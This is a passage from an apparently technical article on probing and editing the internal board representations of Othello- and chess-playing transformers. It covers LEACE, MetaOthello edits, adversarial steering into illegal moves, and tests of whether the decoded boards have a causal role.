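which is 2 or 0 when *y* is 1, and 0 or −2 when *y* is −1. A new probe can identify *y* whenever the sum isn't zero and guess otherwise, so it is right 75% of the time. A constant answer is right 50% of the time.

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that does guarantee linear guardedness. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, then removes every direction correlated with the feature. In the example, a linear probe would then do no better than giving a constant answer. A nonlinear probe might still recover the feature.

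The Othello test measured the new probe's accuracy but didn't check which moves Othello-GPT predicts without those directions, so even a successful removal wouldn't show whether the network needs them. To find out, an experimenter would run the altered activations through the remaining layers and check whether this harms the move predictions more than removing the same number of random directions does.

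### Probes that edit another game's board

*MetaOthello* used networks trained on two games at once to compare edits made with the correct game's probe and edits made with another game's probe. In the NoMidFlip variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line. In the DelFlank variant, a move removes enclosed discs, and players may place a disc next to any of their own.

The classic and NoMidFlip probes had a cosine similarity of about 0.95, so unsurprisingly each could be used to edit the board in the other's game. The DelFlank probe's similarity to the classic probe was only about 0.67, yet the classic probe also worked in its place. The simplest explanation is that the network uses one representation of the board for both games. An effective edit with the classic probe therefore doesn't show that the probe's direction is specific to the classic game.

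The edits may be strong enough to make the two probes look more interchangeable than they are. If their directions have equal length, a push of 5 along the classic direction moves the activations 0.67 × 5 = 3.35 along the DelFlank direction. If a push of 3 along the DelFlank direction is enough to change the board, both edits succeed. Testing lower strengths would show whether the classic probe needs a larger push than the DelFlank probe.

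Editing all eight layers is a further problem because each edit can overwrite a correction the network has just made. The result therefore can't show which layers use the board or how well the network resists a false board.

The researchers also made more local edits to the network's record of which game it is playing. They took move sequences that were legal in both classic Othello and NoMidFlip, and measured the probability the network gave to next moves legal in only one of the two games. Without an edit, 48% of that probability went to moves legal only in classic Othello. Editing a few components in the fourth and fifth layers raised the share to 68% or lowered it to 1%, depending on the direction of the edit. As a control, they edited the next most important attention head in the fifth layer along its own direction for distinguishing the two games, and the share did not change. This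 control is stricter than an edit along a random direction, because the head carries some of the same information.

Switching off these components lowered the total probability on legal moves only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.01% to 1.15%. A removal test that averages over all positions can therefore miss a component that the network needs only in the few positions where the two games have different legal moves.

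## Comparing the decoded board with the moves the network makes

If a network chooses its moves using the board that a probe reads, mistakes on that board should sometimes lead to illegal moves. Researchers can look for this without editing anything, by comparing the probe's reading with the network's top prediction for the same positions.

### The four-cell comparison

Each position goes into one of four cells, depending on whether the decoded board is right and whether the predicted move is legal:

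| | Predicted move is legal | Predicted move is illegal |
|---|---|---|
| **Decoded board is right** | The network may use the board, or other rules may give the same move | The network doesn't use the board for this move, or uses it but applies the rules wrongly |
| **Decoded board is wrong** | The mistake doesn't affect this move, the network found the move another way, or the probe misread a good record | The wrong board may have caused the illegal move |

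The counts are informative only when compared with what they would be if decoding errors and illegal predictions were unrelated. Suppose the decoded board is right in 8,000 of 10,000 positions and the network makes 100 illegal predictions. With no relationship, about 80 of the 100 would fall in positions where the decoded board is right and 20 where it is wrong. If the actual numbers are 30 and 70, illegal predictions are about nine times as common when the decoded board is wrong (3.5% against 0.375%).

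A difference like this can also arise because some positions make both errors more likely. Suppose that 4% of decoded boards are wrong and 0.2% of moves are illegal in the first half of the game, rising to 36% and 1.8% in the second half. Even if the two errors are unrelated within each half, in the combined data illegal moves will be almost twice as common when the board is wrong as when it is right (1.64% against 0.84%). It is therefore best to compare positions with the same move number.

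The comparison also depends on how much of the board must be decoded correctly. A misread disc in a distant corner usually can't affect the predicted move, so a narrower version of the test covers only the squares that determine whether that move is legal. In Othello, these are the squares on the lines running out from the square being played.

### Checking illegal moves against the decoded board

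The next step is to check whether each illegal move would be legal on the decoded board. Suppose Black opens at C4 and the probe misses the flip, so the decoded board still has a white disc on D4. If the network then predicts D6 for White, the move is illegal on the real board but legal on the decoded one, so the misread disc could explain it. The misread disc would not explain a prediction of A1, which is illegal on both boards.

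Some of the network's illegal moves will be legal on a wrongly decoded board by chance. To estimate how many, an experimenter can take the real board, change as many random squares as the probe got wrong, and check whether the same move is legal there. If 40% of illegal moves are legal on the decoded boards and 5% are legal on the randomly changed ones, the decoded boards explain far more of the illegal moves than chance would.

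The check also works on the set of all moves to which the network gives a reasonable probability. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* compares such sets by intersection over union, the number of moves in both sets divided by the number in either. In the example above, the real board allows C3, C5 and E3, and the decoded board allows C5, E3, B4, D6 and F4. If the network's likely moves are C5, E3 and D6, their score is 3/5 = 0.6 against the decoded board and 2/4 = 0.5 against the real one, a slightly better fit to the decoded board.

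This version needs care with networks trained on human games, because these networks give legal but bad moves very little probability. Even if such a network tracks the game perfectly, its set of likely moves will not closely match the legal moves on either board.

### Steering chess networks into illegal moves

Good networks make too few illegal moves to fill the right-hand column of the table. Balogh and Jelasity got chess networks to make many more by having an opponent choose its moves to provoke them.

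Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks, each with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. They used six sets of training games: three of random games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million), 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase database, 8 million games by the chess engine Stockfish, and 16 million human games from Lichess. They trained four networks on each set. One learned to predict the next move in the usual way, and another learned to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves. The other two had the same goals, but each was trained together with a linear board probe, and the probe's errors were also used to adjust the network's weights.

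On ordinary test games, the networks' moves were legal between 94.65% and 99.98% of the time. In the steered games, the opponent played White and made only legal moves, while the network played Black and chose the move it rated most probable. An attack succeeded if the network made an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game was over. Each opponent played 1,000 games against each network, starting from openings in the network's training data.

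This table gives the share of games in which the attack succeeded for three networks trained in the usual way. Most of the Lichess figures are calculated from the changes that Balogh and Jelasity report for other openings.

| How White chooses a move | 500,000 random games | 10 million random games | 16 million Lichess games |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 95.4% | 67.3% | 10.7% |
| The move the network thinks most likely | 41.9% | 17.2% | 28.7% |
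| The move the network thinks least likely | 94.6% | 51.6% | about 7% |
| The move after which the probe's error is largest | 88.6% | 54.1% | about 6% |
| The move after which some illegal reply is most probable | 99.6% | 97.2% | 38–39% |

Steering by illegal replies succeeded nearly every time against most of the 24 networks. The main exceptions were the networks trained to predict the next move in Stockfish or Lichess games, and even these did much worse in unfamiliar positions. The success rate against the Lichess network rose to 66.7% when games started with 20 random moves, and to 86.4% with 60.

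These rates are for whole games, so they aren't comparable with the rate of legal moves. The Lichess network's moves are legal 99.85% of the time, but if its errors were independent, it would still make at least one illegal move in about 7% of games in which it played 50 moves.

Many of the failures also have little to do with the board. No training game was longer than 150 moves, counting both sides, and many of the networks suddenly became unreliable beyond that point. Other failures were wrong predictions that the game was over. For the network trained on 10 million random games, steering by illegal replies produced an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a wrong ending in 50.2%.

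### Steering by probe error

When the opponent played to maximise the probe's error, the probe misread far more of the board than in ordinary games. Yet this opponent caused fewer failures than random play did. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the decoded board has little to do with the network's moves.

Their breakdown of the failures makes the case weaker. These are the figures for the network trained on 10 million random games:

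| How White chooses a move | All failures | Illegal moves | Wrong endings | Not in either column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% | 41.6% |
| To maximise the probe's error | 54.1% | 13.4% | 38.2% | 2.5% |

The failures in the last column probably happened after the 150-move limit. If so, random play caused more failures overall only because its games ran long enough for the network to break down. Games against the random opponent lasted about 107 moves on average after the opening, compared with about 44 against the probe-error opponent. Without the failures in the last column, steering by probe error caused twice as many failures as random play (51.6% against 25.7%).

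The same reversal appears in 11 of the 12 networks trained on random games. Random play had the higher overall success rate against all 12, but steering by probe error produced more of the illegal moves in the breakdown for those 11. This is weak evidence of a link between the decoded board and the network's moves, because positions where the probe makes errors may be hard for the network for other reasons. Against the Lichess network, steering by probe error had almost no effect.

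### A ratio with two descriptions

Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether the illegal moves from the probe-error games were legal on the decoded board. They report one ratio for each network. They describe it in the table caption as the share of these moves that are legal on the decoded board, but in the text as the share that are illegal there.

The ratio is low for the networks with the most training data, and Balogh and Jelasity conclude that misleading the probe did not cause the illegal moves. Only the caption's description of the ratio fits this conclusion. If 14.4% of a network's illegal moves are legal on the decoded board, the other 85.6% are illegal on both boards, so the probe's mistakes can't explain them. Under the text's description, 85.6% of the illegal moves would be legal on the decoded board, which would be strong evidence that the network uses that board.

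The accuracy of the probes also supports the caption:

| Training games | When the probe was trained | Squares read correctly in ordinary games | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | After the network | 84.2% | 38.6% |
| 10 million random | After the network | 95.5% | 14.4% |
| 10 million random | With the network | 100.0% | 5.1% |
| 16 million Lichess | After the network | 97.0% | 19.3% |
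| 16 million Lichess | With the network | 100.0% | 2.3% |

When a probe reads almost every square correctly, the decoded board is nearly the same as the real one, so almost no moves that are illegal on the real board should be legal on the decoded one. The share here is close to zero, as expected.

The ratio is hard to interpret even when it is described correctly. Balogh and Jelasity don't report the ratio for randomly damaged boards, so 14.4% could be far above chance or close to it. It is also unclear whether the ratio counts wrong endings as illegal moves. If it does, and none of those endings was right on the decoded board, the 14.4% would correspond to about 55% of the real illegal moves (14.4 × 51.6 ÷ 13.4).

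### Whether the decoded boards have a causal role

The abstract of *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* concludes that, in most of the networks, the decoded boards have no causal role in predicting moves. The body makes the more cautious claim that the causal connection is limited. Besides the results above, the paper offers two arguments.

Training the Lichess network together with a probe barely changed how often its moves were legal, which was 99.83% of the time with the probe and 99.85% without it. Since the jointly trained probe reads essentially every square correctly, nearly all of the jointly trained network's illegal moves in ordinary games occur when the decoded board is correct.

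The other argument uses gradients. Balogh and Jelasity computed two directions of change in the network's last activation vector: the one that would most increase the probe's error and the one that would most increase the error in predicting the move. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was between 0 and 0.034 for all 24 networks, so they were almost at right angles. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the two tasks rely on separate parts of the vector.

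Both arguments depend on which layer the probes read. They all read the last layer, after which the network only rescales the vector and computes a weighted sum for each possible output. A rook can move from A1 to A3 only if several facts are true together, including that the rook is on A1 and that A2 is empty. A weighted sum can't check such combinations in general, so the network has to work out the legal moves before this point. A network that relied entirely on its board in the middle layers would therefore no longer need it in the last one.

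This also explains why joint training might not help. It forces the network to keep a readable board up to the last layer, but an accurate board there comes too late to improve the moves. The board may also be slightly harder to decode by then, although this is probably a smaller problem. In a chess network of almost the same design, Davis and colleagues found that probe accuracy fell only from 95% in the middle layers to 94% in the last.

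Nearly perpendicular directions are also normal in a space with this many dimensions. Ignoring the sign, two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average cosine similarity of about 0.03. Cao and colleagues give a figure of 0.035 for Othello-GPT's 512 dimensions. With the signs included, random similarities would average almost exactly zero over thousands of games, so the Lichess network's average of 0.034 is small but probably not due to chance, and it may reflect a slight connection.

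These results show that a board decoded from the last layer poorly predicts when the network will make an illegal move. They don't contradict the successful edits by Karvonen and by Davis and colleagues, which were made in the middle layers of other chess networks. Balogh and Jelasity never edited the activations, so they didn't test directly whether the networks use the board.

An experiment on the same 24 networks could settle the question:

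1. Train probes at every layer, with separate probes for White's and Black's turns.
2. Collect illegal moves by steering, and keep those where a middle-layer probe misreads a square that affects the move.
3. Edit the activations at that layer so that the probe reads the square correctly.
4. Check whether the network now chooses a legal move.
5. Repeat with edits of the same length to other squares and in random directions.

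If correcting the square prevents many more illegal moves than the control edits do, the wrong board was causing those moves. If the correction makes no difference, but edits to other boards change the moves as they do in Karvonen's networks, the network uses its board and something else causes these errors. If no edit works at any layer, the claim that the boards have no causal role becomes much more plausible.

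### Legal moves computed before the board

The four-cell comparison can also be made layer by layer. Nanda and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that, late in the game, Othello-GPT's legal moves are often correct at an earlier layer than its board. At that earlier layer, those positions fall in the cell for a wrong board and a legal move.

The network still seems to use its board late in the game. Nanda and colleagues edited the board in 1,000 positions after move 30 and measured an average legal-move error of 0.112, compared with 1.988 without the edit. The edits reduced the error by 94%, nearly as much as the 96% reduction over the whole game. One explanation they offer is that early layers make a first guess with simple rules, and later layers refine it using the board. Since the edits covered every layer, the later layers could correct the guess to fit the edited board.

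The first guess may need very little information. If six squares are empty and all six are legal, a network that tracks only which squares are empty will have exactly the right set of moves. If five of the six are legal, picking five at random gives the right set one time in six. Counting how often every empty square is legal would show how much of the pattern needs a more complicated explanation.

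### One board reached by different moves

Another test that needs no edit compares two games that reach the same board by different moves. In Othello, the legal moves depend only on the board and whose turn it is. A network that chooses moves from its record of the board should therefore allow the same moves in both games. This comes close to testing whether the record is causally complete, because any difference in the output must come from something other than the state.

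Vafa and colleagues used this test on both of the original Othello networks:

1. Find two different openings that lead to the same board.
2. After the first opening, let the network generate 30 continuations, using only moves to which it gives a probability above 1%.
3. Check whether the network also gives every one of those moves a probability above 1% after the second opening.
4. Score the pair as 1 if every move passes and 0 if any move fails.

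They call the average score compression precision. They also took pairs of different boards and measured how well the network recognised which continuations are legal from one but not the other:

| Network | Same board treated alike | Different boards, precision | Different boards, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
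| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The score of 0.98 is impressive because the test is strict. Each pair gets 1,500 checks, from 30 continuations of 50 moves each, and scores zero if any check fails. If a network had an independent 99.9% chance of passing each check, it would pass all 1,500 for only 22% of pairs.

The same strictness makes the championship network's score of zero hard to interpret. When ten moves are legal, a network trained on random games gives each about 10%, far above the 1% threshold. A network trained on expert games gives many legal moves a probability close to 1%, so a move could get 1.1% after one opening and 0.9% after the other. That would count as a complete failure, even though the network treats the two openings almost identically.

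A second experiment by Vafa and colleagues doesn't depend on the threshold. They let each network play out games by choosing its most probable moves, but replaced some of these with random legal moves. With no replacements, all the championship network's games were legal. When each move had a 1% chance of being replaced, only 66% were. About 45% of 60-move games would have at least one replacement, so roughly three quarters of those games contained an illegal move. With a 10% chance, only 5% of the championship network's games were legal, compared with 97% for the network trained on random games, which shows that the championship network depends on familiar sequences of moves.

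The test of identical boards mainly covers openings. Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games and used boards that appeared in at least two of the games. Random games rarely reach the same board after the first few moves, so the result doesn't show whether Othello-GPT treats different routes to the same midgame board alike.

Vafa and colleagues also applied the test to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. In the one trained on random routes, a linear probe found the current intersection 99% of the time, and almost every predicted turn was valid. Yet its score for treating identical states alike was only 0.50. The score was 1.00 when they checked just the next turn, so the failures appeared only in longer continuations. A network can therefore have an accurate probe and make valid next moves but still behave inconsistently over longer sequences.

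Davis and colleagues compared activations instead of predictions. They took 200,000 sequences of chess moves, kept the boards that at least ten different sequences had reached, and measured the cosine similarity between the activation vectors that different sequences produced for the same board. At every layer, these vectors were more similar than vectors in general. The average difference in similarity grew from 0.04 before the first layer to 0.70 after the last. They conclude that the network represents a position independently of the moves that led to it.

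Their results support the weaker claim that different routes to the same board give similar activations. Chess games that reach the same board usually contain most of the same moves in a different order, so a network that recorded only which moves had occurred would also produce similar vectors. The small excess before the first layer shows that this kind of overlap can raise similarity, because the vector there contains only the latest item in the move list and its place in that list.

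Othello offers a way to separate the two explanations, because the same moves in a different order can give different boards. In the federation's notation, compare these two openings:

- C4, C3, E6, C5
- C4, C5, E6, C3

Each player has placed discs on the same squares in both openings, but D4 is white after the first and black after the second. If Black now plays B4, D4 flips to black in the first game and the two boards become identical. If Black plays B5 instead, D4 still differs, and White can play D6 only in the first game.

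A network that tracks the board should have more similar activations in the two games after B4 than after B5, and after B5 it should predict D6 in only one of them. A network that records only who played where should show no such difference between B4 and B5. One pair of openings is weak evidence, but an Othello program could find thousands of similar pairs, including some later in the game.

### Sorting illegal moves by the rule they break

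The kind of illegal move a network makes gives a clue to which part of its record is wrong. Cao and colleagues divide illegal Othello moves into three classes:

| Illegal move | What the network may have got wrong |
|---|---|
| On an occupied square | Which squares are empty |
| On an empty square, without enclosing any enemy discs | The colours of the discs, or how to apply the rule |
| On a square where only the opponent could legally play | Whose turn it is |

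The last class would be especially useful after a pass. If a network missed the pass, it would predict moves for the wrong player, and many of its illegal moves would fall in this class. Cao and colleagues leave out positions where a player must pass, so they didn't test this.

For chess, Balogh and Jelasity sorted the errors into seven types. Only two of these, moving a piece from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece, clearly point to a wrong board. The most common errors were of other types, such as moving a blocked piece or putting the king next to the enemy king. Networks trained on random games did worst on king moves. Whether a king move is legal depends on which squares the enemy attacks, which is another reason why a network can track every piece correctly, use that board to choose a move, and still make an illegal one.

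Cao and colleagues also tested whether Othello-GPT's activations differ after legal and illegal moves. They took positions from 800 games, added either the real move or an illegal one, and trained linear probes on the activations after layer 5. One probe separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. On a separate set of games, its AUROC was 0.94, meaning that it would score a random illegal move above a random legal one 94% of the time. Another probe, which also had to name the class of illegal move, was 78% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing.

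Some of this accuracy may come from the square alone. Squares near the centre fill up early, so a move there late in the game is probably illegal whatever the rest of the board looks like. A baseline that uses only the square and the move number would show how much the probes gain from the board. Cao and colleagues compared pairs of legal moves, for which the AUROC was close to 0.5, but this doesn't measure how well the square alone predicts whether a move is legal.

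They also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activation vector moves from one input position to the next:

*d*ₜ = ‖*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁‖,

where *z*ₜ is the vector after move *t*. The detector compares each distance with the usual one at that point in a legal game, then compares the average over four moves starting with the suspect one with the average over the four before it. Unusually short distances count as a sign of an illegal move. The AUROC was 0.68, or 0.75 when they measured the distances between the features of a sparse autoencoder.

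The detector does better than chance but is of little use for catching illegal moves. At the threshold Cao and colleagues chose, it flags 66% of illegal moves and 32% of legal ones. If 0.2% of moves are illegal, roughly the rate in games that Othello-GPT plays by itself, only about one in 240 flagged moves would be illegal.

In all these tests, the researchers inserted the illegal moves themselves. The network might have given most of them almost no probability, so the activations may reflect a move's low probability rather than its illegality. Testing the probe on Othello-GPT's own illegal moves would be more informative, because the network gives them high probability. Cao and colleagues already have 115 games in which it made one. If the legality probe classed those moves as illegal once they were in the list, the network would have enough information to detect the error one step after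 making it. If the probe classed them as legal, the network's record of the board was probably wrong both before and after the move.
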